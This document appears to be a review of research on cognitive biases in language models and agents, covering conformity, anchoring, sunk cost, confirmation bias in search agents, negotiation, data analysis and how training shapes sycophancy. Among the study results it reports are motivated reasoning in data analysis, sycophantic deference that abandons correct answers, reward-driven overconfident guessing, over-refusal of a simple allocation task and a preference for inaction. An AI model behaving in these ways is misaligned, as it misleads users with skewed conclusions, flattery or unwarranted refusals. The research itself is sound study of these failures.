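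Finally, a seemingly biased answer may be a reasonable use of the only information available. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, reduced this problem by telling models that the anchor came from an unrelated random-number generator. The anchors were one and a half times the true value or two thirds of it. Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95 on a logarithmic version of the anchoring index, which means it nearly copied numbers it had been told were random. The anchors barely affected GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, GPT-6.1 Sol already knew many of the answers in preliminary tests, so its result is weak evidence of how it would treat a random number when it was unsure.

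Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment on conformity shows how much uncertainty matters. They first had six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, fill a gap in each of ten sentences 100 times to find out which words each model used and how often. Each model then chose from its most common answer, a less common alternative and two unrelated words. It did this before and after reading that the other participants had all picked the alternative.

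When ten participants supported a word that the model often used but that was not its favourite, that word's share of the answers rose by 49 percentage points on average. The rise was 30 points for a word that the model had never used but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. Such a word would have changed the sentence's meaning, so choosing it is the closest equivalent to choosing a line of obviously the wrong length. Where several words fit, a unanimous group is some evidence about which is best, so part of this conformity may be sensible.

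### Naming the experiment

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tests several of these explanations at once with a benchmark called PsyAgentBench. Bose ran each experiment in four forms. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the content was either the textbook version or an invented equivalent. In the invented version of Asch's task, for example, the model matched strings of symbols instead of lines, after scripted participants had given their answers.

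A standing tendency should appear in all four forms. If the model is recalling a famous result, the effect should be strongest with textbook content. If it is doing what it seems to have been asked to do, the effect should depend on the name. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, without a persona. The human figures are Bose's summaries of earlier research.

| Effect (%) | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
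|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 37 | 0 | 83 | 0 | 39 |
| Framing | 50 | 2 | 62 | 2 | 79 |
| Anchoring | 49 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 101 |
| Sunk cost | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figure for conformity is the share of trials on which the model gave the group's wrong answer. For framing and sunk cost, it is the difference in percentage points between the two versions of the problem. For anchoring, it is the anchoring index times 100, so 100 means the model in effect repeated the anchor.

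gpt-oss-120B never followed the group on the unnamed line task, but did so on 83.3 per cent of trials when the prompt said that it was taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. In its written answers, it stated the correct length and then overrode it to agree with the others. The line task is so famous that the model could probably have recognised it without the name, although Bose did not check. If it did, recognition alone was not enough to produce conformity, and the name acted more like a request. The prompt also included the word "conformity", which hints at the expected answer. Bose suggests giving the task a false label, such as "anchoring", to see whether the model follows the label or the task, but has not yet run that test.

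Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B conformed on less than 1 per cent of trials, with or without the name. When Bose added a persona that was warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, the 70B model conformed on 46 per cent of the named line trials. Replacing the lines with symbols reduced this to 4 per cent, as one would expect if the model was drawing on its knowledge of the original experiment. With the same persona, the switch to symbols reduced gpt-oss-120B's conformity only from 97 to 86 per cent.

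Framing also appeared only when the prompt named it. The effect was larger for the invented scenario than for the textbook disease, so gpt-oss-120B was not just reproducing the published percentages. It may still have been reproducing the general result expected of a framing experiment. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the difference in size could be due to the particular stories. When the prompt named framing but the persona was sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others, the effect reversed, to −32 points for the textbook scenario and −46 for the invented one. A stable tendency would not normally reverse because of one sentence about being disagreeable.

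Anchoring followed the opposite pattern. On real facts, gpt-oss-120B gave the answer it had learned regardless of the anchor, while on invented quantities it answered with something close to the anchor, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. The anchor was the only number available for the invented quantities, so staying close to it could be reasonable even though it looks like extreme bias. A person asked whether an imaginary mineral costs more than $40, and then asked to guess its price, might sensibly say something near $40. People also anchor on subjects they know a little about, and Bose had no questions on subjects that gpt-oss-120B had only partly learned.

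Without a persona, the sunk cost effect was exactly zero in all four forms, and no persona changed it by more than 2 points. The test may have been too easy, because the scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping would be more cost-effective. An agent's own history may matter more, since *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports sunk cost effects of 15 points for Claude Opus 5 and 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

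Bose ran the conformity experiment on all three models but the other four experiments only on gpt-oss-120B, so the contrast between the effects has so far been found in only one open model.

### Refusals and misplaced standards

The fifth experiment tested favouritism towards one's own group. Social psychologists have found that people give more to members of their own group even when the groups differ only in something trivial, such as whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. When Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between such groups, the response was often a refusal.

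When the prompt named the experiment and used the painting groups, the model refused 24 per cent of the time without a persona, but only about 2 per cent of the time with either the agreeable or the disagreeable persona. Naming the experiment raised refusals for the painting groups from 14 to 24 per cent, but lowered them from 19 to 10 per cent for invented groups formed by a coin toss.

Missing answers distort the measurement because nobody knows what they would have been. On a scale of favouritism from 0, an even split, to 1, everything to one's own group, 76 of 100 answers might average 0.24 while the other 24 are refusals. The true average could be 0.18 if the model would have split those 24 evenly, or 0.42 if it would have given everything to its own group. The human average is about 0.35, so the model could show either less favouritism than people or more. Comparing the model with and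 without a persona is also unreliable, because one set of answers is nearly complete and the other is missing many.

Researchers can easily overlook refusals. Bose's program at first recorded them as unreadable answers because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model used curly ones.

Another of Bose's experiments failed because its standard of correctness didn't suit a language model. People tend to overestimate how many others share their preferences, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Researchers test for it by comparing each person's estimate with the actual share in the group. In Bose's version, the group consisted of repeated samples from one model, which nearly all gave the same answer. The model's estimates would have been plausible for a human group, but they were 4 to 19 points below the actual share among the samples. The test therefore seemed to show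 the reverse of the human bias. Bose treats this as a measurement error and recommends comparing the estimates with an outside population.

### Forty-five models and eight biases

In a much broader study, *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models. They used 220 scenarios that they wrote with psychologists and then varied by changing names, numbers and the amount of detail. The average share of answers consistent with a bias ranged from 17.8 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

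The table gives an example of each bias, with the results for o4-mini and GPT-4.1.

| Bias | Example of a biased answer | o4-mini (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Putting Florida's population in the hundreds of thousands after reading that 130,000 people used its interstates | 28 | 21 |
| Availability | Thinking driving is safer than flying because of a friend's frightening flight | 2 | 4 |
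| Confirmation | Asking for flu medicine after assuming flu, although the doctor suspects strep | 3 | 1 |
| Framing | Preferring a surgeon with an 83% success rate to one with an 11% death rate | 6 | 19 |
| Overattribution | Rejecting an irritable job candidate without asking whether something is wrong | 34 | 11 |
| Prospect theory | Taking 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average | 19 | 25 |
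| Representativeness | Assuming that the smartly dressed person is the therapist and the one in overalls the electrician | 28 | 47 |
| Interpretation | Deciding that unexplained laughter is a good or bad sign | 22 | 15 |
| Average | | 17.8 | 17.9 |

These percentages are how often models chose an answer that Knipper's team had classed as biased. They don't measure how much the biasing detail changed the models' answers, because the team didn't compare each prompt with a version that lacked that detail. A model that picked at random from "good", "bad" and "neither" in the laughter scenario would count as biased two thirds of the time, so some of the high figures for very small models may reflect guessing.

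Some of the standards are also questionable. Someone who takes a guaranteed 100 coins may dislike risk, which many economists regard as a legitimate preference. In the example for representativeness, clothes are evidence about a person's job, so if one of two people is an electrician, the one in overalls is the better guess. Representativeness had the highest rate of supposedly biased answers across the 45 models, at just over half, but some of those answers may reflect sound reasoning.

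Even if one accepts the standards, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 look equally biased on average but have different weaknesses. o4-mini blamed the person instead of the circumstances three times as often as GPT-4.1 did, which is a concern for a company that wants help with job interviews. GPT-4.1 would be the riskier choice for comparing statistics that hospitals present in different ways.

A single score can also hide the direction of an effect. If an auditor averaged Kraishan's scores, the models' human-like anchoring would partly cancel their reversed framing. Ignoring the signs would prevent the cancellation but make the two look like the same fault. Bose planned to report one replication score but dropped it after seeing the results, because it hid the differences between effects that appear only when named, effects that depend on knowledge, and effects that never appear.

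A model's score for a particular bias can also depend on the conversation. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested eight older models with and without a neutral message from the user before the main question. The message raised the average size of the measured bias in Llama 3.1 8B from 0.35 to 0.44 (the maximum is 1) but lowered it in Claude 3.5 Haiku from 0.39 to 0.29. Claude was therefore more biased than Llama on isolated prompts but less biased in a conversation, which is how most people would use it.

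## Biases in agents that search, negotiate and analyse data

One neutral message before a question can change how much bias a model shows, and an agent's prompt usually contains far more than that, including its earlier searches, the documents it opened and its failed attempts. Acting also gives an agent two more ways to go wrong. The agent chooses which evidence to look at, so a poor early choice can keep it from seeing the facts that would have corrected the mistake. Each step also becomes part of the input for the next one, even if it achieved nothing. For example, a failed attempt to open a locked drawer doesn't change the drawer, but it is added to the text from which the model produces its next action.

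### The order of search results

For *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Yanru Xiao and Yingwei Yu built 1,000 small collections of documents about invented people and events, so that no model could answer from memory. Each collection held 19 to 29 documents, and a document was typically under 20 words long. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5. An agent could run a search, which returned up to three titles with short extracts, or open a document to read it in full. Both actions counted towards a fixed limit.

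One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The right answer was Ines Ashdown, but some documents named Maren Morrow. The first page of results always contained one document supporting Ashdown, one supporting Morrow and one irrelevant document. Xiao and Yu changed only whether the misleading document or the correct one came first. This is a kind of anchoring, with the first result as the anchor instead of a number.

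Putting the misleading document first detectably raised the share of wrong answers in nine models. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5, and was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 returned too many empty responses for a reliable estimate. GLM-5's increase was small partly because it declined to choose between the candidates in 89 per cent of trials, which the researchers did not count as wrong answers.

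When the researchers put the full text of all the documents in the prompt, they detected an order effect only in Qwen3-Next, of 7.5 points. This suggests that agents are more sensitive to order when they have to search, but the two tasks differed in other ways. The prompt contained three documents supporting the right person and two supporting the wrong one, so a model could answer correctly by following the majority of documents. Searching agents had only three actions. An agent that searched once and opened both relevant results had read one document on each side, so the order may have broken the tie. Some models also avoided wrong answers in the full-evidence task by not answering, as GLM-5 did in about two thirds of those trials. A closer comparison would give models one document on each side in both tasks.

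Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol seem to make errors for different reasons, judging by which documents they opened. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials in which it opened a document supporting the right one, but it answered wrongly in 43 per cent of the other 142. GPT-5.6 Sol opened a correct document in 193 of 200 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69 per cent of those. Telling an agent to read more might therefore help Opus 5 more than Sol.

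### Dead ends and sunk costs

To study sunk cost, Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of earlier work. In one task, the agent had to find which organisation was founded by the curator of the Norwick Trials, an invented event. This took four documents, which led from the curator's delegation to her name, her biography and the organisation. The record showed ten steps along a different trail, which started from the organising committee and never reached the answer. The agent then had 12 more actions. The researchers counted it as switching if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the trail that led to the answer.

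A long record might discourage switching just because it is long. The researchers therefore also tested a neutral record with the same structure and nearly the same length, in which ten searches found only irrelevant documents. Let p₀ be the share of trials with a switch after no record, p_N the share after the neutral record and p_D the share after the dead-end record. Then

p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

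or, in words, the total drop in switching is the effect of context length plus the effect of dead-end work. For Qwen3-Next, the three shares were 100, 87 and 23.5 per cent. The total drop of 76.5 points was therefore made up of 13.0 points from length and 63.5 from the dead end.

None of the other eight tested models switched less after the neutral record. The dead-end record reduced switching by 3.6 to 17.4 points in seven of them and had no effect on MiniMax M2.5. The researchers could not run this test on Fable 5 because its safety filter blocks invented histories.

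Whether this is a sunk cost effect is debatable. After the record, the prompt told the agent to "continue your investigation from where you left off", which a cooperative agent could read as an instruction to stay on the same trail. The neutral record offered no promising trail. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) gives a feeling of responsibility for the original decision as one explanation for such persistence in people. But Xiao and Yu detected no difference between agents told that the earlier work was their own and agents told that another assistant had done it. The agents seem to have followed whatever trail was in the prompt, regardless of whose work it was.

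The effect may also differ when an agent does the unproductive work itself. In a further test, the search tool steered an agent's first five searches towards the dead end and then returned to normal. Qwen3-Next usually finished before it reached a normal search, but it switched in 24 of the 25 trials where it reached one. Those trials may be unusual, but they suggest that the agent can change direction.

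These details help to reconcile the results with those from Bose's short scenarios, which produced no sunk cost effect but also stated that continuing had poor prospects. A searching agent has to discover that a line of search is unproductive, and its record of past work is also its main evidence about where to look next. Bose's result came from gpt-oss-120B, which Xiao and Yu did not test, so differences between models could also contribute to the discrepancy.

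Models also show persistence in other tasks with many steps. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) adapts a psychology experiment on why people stick with goals they would do better to abandon. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people. GPT-5 persisted more than people and so completed fewer goals.

Failed steps can also make an agent less likely to finish its task. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent controls through text. They paused tasks partway through and inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages, without changing the state of the household or the number of remaining actions. Three failures inserted halfway through cut the success rate by 8.8 points. Neutral text of the same length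 cut it by 5.9 points, so the failures accounted for the other 2.9. Across all versions of the experiment, this extra loss was between 1.9 and 3.8 points, far smaller than the effect of dead-end work on Qwen3-Next's searches.

### When the user suggests a wrong answer

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes. To test for it, Xiao and Yu had the user name a wrong answer, admit to being unsure and ask the agent to check. Three records from the time supported the right answer, and three later records supported the wrong one.

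The suggestion caused no detectable loss of accuracy in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The table shows the six models that it did affect. "Found" means that evidence against the suggestion appeared in the search results, and "opened" means that the agent read such evidence in full. For the last two columns, the researchers kept the wrong suggestion but also told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis. All figures are in percentage points.

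| Model | Loss of accuracy | Fall in evidence found | Fall in evidence opened | Change in opening after instruction | Change in accuracy after instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | +34.0 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | +39.5 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | +22.5 | +23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | +7.0 | −10.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | +1.5 | +30.1 |
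| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | not tested | not tested |

The two GPT-5.6 models mostly went wrong because they did not find the opposing evidence. Qwen3-Next usually found it but often did not open it. The other three opened it nearly as often as before but still became less accurate. MiniMax gave the suggested answer in 45 per cent of the trials where it had read evidence against that answer.

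Opening more counter-evidence does not necessarily improve accuracy. After the instruction, MiniMax opened it more often but became less accurate. GLM-5 became far more accurate even though it opened counter-evidence barely more often than before. A company would therefore misjudge both models if it checked only whether they had consulted opposing sources.

Part of the effect on the GPT-5.6 models may come from the search tool. With the wrong suggestion, 79 per cent of Luna's queries contained the suggested name, compared with 14 per cent without the suggestion. The tool matched keywords, so searching for a name tended to return documents that mentioned it. A search engine that handles meaning better might return more balanced results.

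The agents may also have been deferring to the user. Correct suggestions from the user raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, whereas asking agents to state their own hypothesis before searching had small and inconsistent effects. This would fit agents whose deference to the user was stronger than their bias towards their own beliefs, although the agents' hypotheses also differed in content from the user's suggestions, which could explain some of the difference.

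### Anchoring in price negotiation

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had pairs of agents haggle over 161 items from classified advertisements. Buyer and seller normally ran on the same model, either GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B or Qwen2.5 32B. In one condition, the researchers told the seller to open above its target price, but not by how much. They ran 322 negotiations for each model in each condition.

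The high opening raised the average final price with all four models. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. Without the instruction to open high, the seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150. With it, the seller opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450.

The researchers scored the buyer 1 for getting its target price and 0 for paying the most it should accept, which they set at three tenths of the way down from the seller's target to the buyer's. For the apartment this maximum is $2,244, so the buyer's score is

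(2,244 − price) / (2,244 − 1,530)

which falls from 0.13 to −0.29. On average, the score fell from −0.04 to −0.41 for GPT-4o and from 0.42 to −0.21 for Llama 3. The agents never saw the maximum, so a negative score does not mean that a buyer broke its instructions.

Warning buyers about the tactic recovered only part of the loss for these four models. With a warning, Llama 3 scored −0.02, still far below 0.42. QwQ, a version of Qwen2.5 trained to reason at length, lost nothing on average when warned. The buyers' assigned personalities made no detectable difference.

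GPT-4o's reported satisfaction did not reliably reflect how well it had negotiated. In 32 of 50 negotiations the researchers examined, the buyer reported more satisfaction after the high opening price, even though it had paid more. It may have counted bargaining the seller down from that price as a success.

An opening offer is evidence of what the seller might accept, unlike an irrelevant number on a wheel of fortune. The instruction may also have made sellers concede less throughout the conversation. In the apartment example, the opening price rose by $200 and the final price by $300, so a buyer copying the change in the anchor would explain only $200 of the increase.

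The evidence from newer models is harder to interpret. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play 100 bargaining games against itself. Opening offers correlated with final prices at 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. However, the researchers did not vary the opening offers experimentally, and they expressed both prices as positions between the seller's cost and the buyer's valuation, which changed from game to game.

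That rescaling can create a correlation by itself. Suppose every seller opens at 50 and every deal closes at 45. If the cost is 20 and the valuation 60, the rescaled opening and closing prices are 0.75 and 0.63. If the cost is 40 and the valuation 80, they are 0.25 and 0.13. The rescaled prices rise and fall together even though the opening offers had no influence on the closing prices. The sellers' opening offers did cluster at round numbers, especially 50, so some of the reported correlation may have arisen this way.

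Negotiating agents can also favour the buyer or the seller in ways that do not match a classic bias. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The least capable models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, and the most capable never did. But when a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer received on average 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. A company could therefore do worse as a buyer or a seller because of the model it chose, even if that model never made an obvious mistake.

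### Prior beliefs in data analysis

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested how the subject of a study affects the methods and conclusions that agents choose when they analyse data. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and could write and run their own code. In the medical task, they received 20,000 invented patient records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang labelled the exposure as alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or X, and kept the numbers the same. In separate questions, all four models had rated alcohol the most likely cause and the vaccine the least likely.

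In every run about alcohol, GLM-5.2 concluded that the exposure caused cancer, but it did so in only 12 per cent of runs about the vaccine. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also reached this conclusion consistently for alcohol but not for the vaccine. Across 1,800 runs, Yang found similar but weaker patterns in tasks about election fraud in the United States or Venezuela and about attacks on Taiwan or Cyprus. GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception because its yes-or-no answers hardly changed except in the election task.

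Drawing different conclusions from the same numbers can be rational. Bayes' rule says that

odds after the data = odds before the data × strength of the evidence

Suppose the data are four times as likely if the exposure is harmful as if it is harmless. Someone who began with even odds of harm should end at 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent, while someone who began at 1 to 9 should end at 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent.

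In motivated reasoning, by contrast, the analyst selects or judges evidence in a way that protects a belief. Yang looked for it in the agents' choice of method. In the first dataset, the exposure raised the odds of cancer by a factor of about 1.8 to 1.9. Adjusting for doctor's visits and medication was a mistake, because both came after the exposure, and it hid much of this effect. Yang then built a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless and the same mistake made it look harmful. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each agent preferred the faulty adjustment.

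| Model | Harmful exposure, "alcohol" | Harmful exposure, "vaccine" | Harmless exposure, "alcohol" | Harmless exposure, "vaccine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 | 72 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 preferred the faulty adjustment in 66 per cent of vaccine runs when it made the vaccine look safer, and in none when it made the vaccine look dangerous. A general belief that vaccine studies need this adjustment would not explain the difference. After first finding the correct result, Opus 4.8 ran an average of 4.5 more commands when the vaccine was harmful, compared with 1.1 when alcohol was harmful. Checking a surprising result more carefully is good practice, unlike choosing a method because of the result it gives. Yang describes the evidence for motivated reasoning as suggestive, and it is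 clearest in the medical task. GLM-5.2's 40 per cent for harmful alcohol must partly reflect ordinary error, because the adjustment weakened a conclusion the model already favoured.

More precise instructions reduced the gap between conclusions about alcohol and the vaccine. For GLM-5.2, the gap fell from 88 to 72 points when the prompt specified the aim as estimating the exposure's total effect, and to 54 points when the prompt also stated that the visits and medication came after the exposure.

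An agent can mislead its user even when it combines its prior beliefs with the data correctly. For example, a health agency that asks what one dataset shows will probably weigh the answer against earlier research. If the agent has already taken that research into account without saying so, the agency will count the research twice.

### Nudges on a shopping site

Agents that operate a screen encounter nudges on many websites. Nudges are design features meant to steer people's choices without removing any options. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents to a mock online grocery shop, where each chose between two products in six categories. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

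For some agents, the shop preselected one product in each category. For others, it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so agents that ignored the nudge would choose the promoted product half the time, as agents in the control group did. With reasoning switched off, agents kept the preselected product 92 per cent of the time and chose the labelled one 96 per cent. With reasoning set to high, the figures were 86 and 98 per cent.

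On average, reasoning therefore weakened one nudge and slightly strengthened the other, but its effect varied widely between models. Reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of preselected products from 84 to 48 per cent, which is about chance. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's choice of labelled products from 91 to 99 per cent.

Halimeh's team based the shop on an experiment with people, and the agents responded more strongly than those people did. But the user in the prompt expressed no preference between the products, so keeping a preselected carton of milk was not clearly a mistake, and customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to prefer one carton to another. To test whether a shop could steer an agent against its user's interests, researchers would need to promote products that cost more or that the user had asked the agent to avoid.

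## How training creates and reduces biases

An agent that repeats a user's wrong suggestion could have learned to do so at several points in its training. A base model learns to predict text written mostly by people, which contains their anchored estimates and loss-averse decisions. The text also describes psychology experiments and their results, so the model can learn how a biased person is supposed to answer. Post-training may add more biases. Its first phase, instruction tuning, can pass on the judgement of whoever wrote the example responses. Its second phase, preference training, relies on human raters, who may prefer agreeable answers to accurate ones.

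Models may pick up biases from biased judgements in human writing or from descriptions of experiments on those biases, and it is hard to tell which. A clean test would need a model trained on human writing with every account of the experiments removed. Yechiam and Tarabeih showed only that models copy a bias they have just read about. Researchers have made more progress in separating the effects of pretraining, the initial training on text, from those of later phases.

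### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets. They used three random seeds for each pairing, which made 12 tuned models. They scored each model from −1 to 1 on each of 32 biases by comparing its responses to prompts with and without a biasing detail. If the instruction data create the biases, models tuned on the same data should have similar scores.

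The scores depended more on the base model than on the instruction data. Itzhak's team measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. It was 0.104 when the team grouped the models by base model, 0.028 when it grouped them by instruction data and 0.014 when it grouped them at random, so even the best grouping was loose. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had tuned.

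One of the 32 tests measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. For valid arguments, the base models showed almost no bias before tuning, with scores of 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After their developers' own tuning, the scores were −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the tuning data, most models still leaned in the direction associated with their base model. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates a hidden tendency that tuning brings out. But OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so their pretraining text may not be the cause. The experiment also left out preference training.

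### Where excessive agreement comes from

Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how this could happen. In an idealised model of preference training,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where the reward is the predicted score from raters and β is the strength of the training. Suppose a base model endorses a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time and corrects it 80 per cent of the time. If endorsing earns 0.5 more reward and β is 2, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by about 2.7, which raises its probability to 40 per cent. A model that never endorsed the belief would still never do so, because the formula only strengthens or weakens what is already there. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting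 a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop agreement from rising.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. One test counted how often a model gave up a correct answer about maths or medicine when a user objected. Another counted how often it sided with the opinion of a user who had described their views. The third measured how often it flattered people who wanted advice, for example by accepting a doubtful premise. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses.

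| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objections | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Objections | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Objections | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
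| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the flattery in response to requests for advice appeared before this training. However, developers had generated much of the instruction data with larger models that had already undergone preference training, so raters' preferences may have influenced the small models indirectly through that data.

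Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two kinds of agreement have different origins. They tested 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When a claim about the answer came before the question, every base model's answers shifted towards it, and they shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger described as usually wrong. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim, so part of this deference is just a response to seeing the option's letter.

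The models' tendency to give way in conversation mostly appeared after pretraining. When the user questioned a correct answer without giving a reason or an alternative, the base models usually kept it. The released models dropped more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6 and 52 per cent of those they held most firmly. The tendency was already present after instruction tuning, and preference training reduced it in Tülu 3.

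These results seem to contradict the high scores of base models in the table. Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B, the base model of Tülu 3. It gave way 59 per cent of the time in Yang's test but at most 20 per cent of the time, at any level of certainty, in Yao's. Differences in the objections probably explain much of the gap. Yang's team escalated from simple disagreement to arguments and citations. When Yao's team named another answer, the model switched about half the time.

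Current assistants still agree with users too much, at least on some subjects. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), quoted by the software developer Willison, reports sycophantic behaviour in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships.

### Narrower answers and too much confidence

The formula for preference training also explains how the training can narrow a model's range of answers. Suppose a base model gives three answers with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and their rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. With β at 1, the probabilities become 66, 24 and 10 per cent. With β at 4, they become 92, 7 and 1 per cent. So even if raters only mildly prefer one answer, the trained model may rarely give the others.

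Yao's team measured a model's preference for its top answer over the runner-up as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Post-training made this lead 2 to 20 times as large, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets and by up to 17 on the fourth. The released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability of 0.89 or more, well above the share of questions they answered correctly. In OLMo 2 the lead grew at every stage, so instruction tuning contributed too.

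These questions were mostly factual, but a similar narrowing on questions of opinion would make it harder for a model to represent a divided population. In an assistant, the problem is confident guessing, which rewards can encourage directly. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, then a guess with a one in five chance of being right earns 0.2 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Deducting more than a quarter of a point for wrong answers would remove the incentive to guess in this case.

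Confidence can also make a model look less sycophantic than it is. Yao and colleagues point out that a claim changes the model's answer only if its push towards another answer is at least as large as the original answer's lead. A claim with a push of 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 5, even though it influences the model equally in both cases. A large lead also makes it harder for a user to correct a wrong answer.

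Preference training might also teach models to describe themselves favourably. People tend to do the same on questionnaires, which psychologists call social desirability bias. The models that Blandfort and Pawar tested predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI in general, but the study covered only fully trained models, so it cannot show which training phase was responsible. On a personality questionnaire, such a bias would make a surrogate seem kinder and calmer than the person it represents, unless the persona overrode it.

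### A stronger preference for doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from failing to act. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that this bias is stronger in language models than in people. They compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. The models usually recommended inaction in the moral dilemmas, though they were more altruistic than the human participants in the other nine problems.

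A second study with 474 people found that most models, unlike people, were also biased towards the word "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

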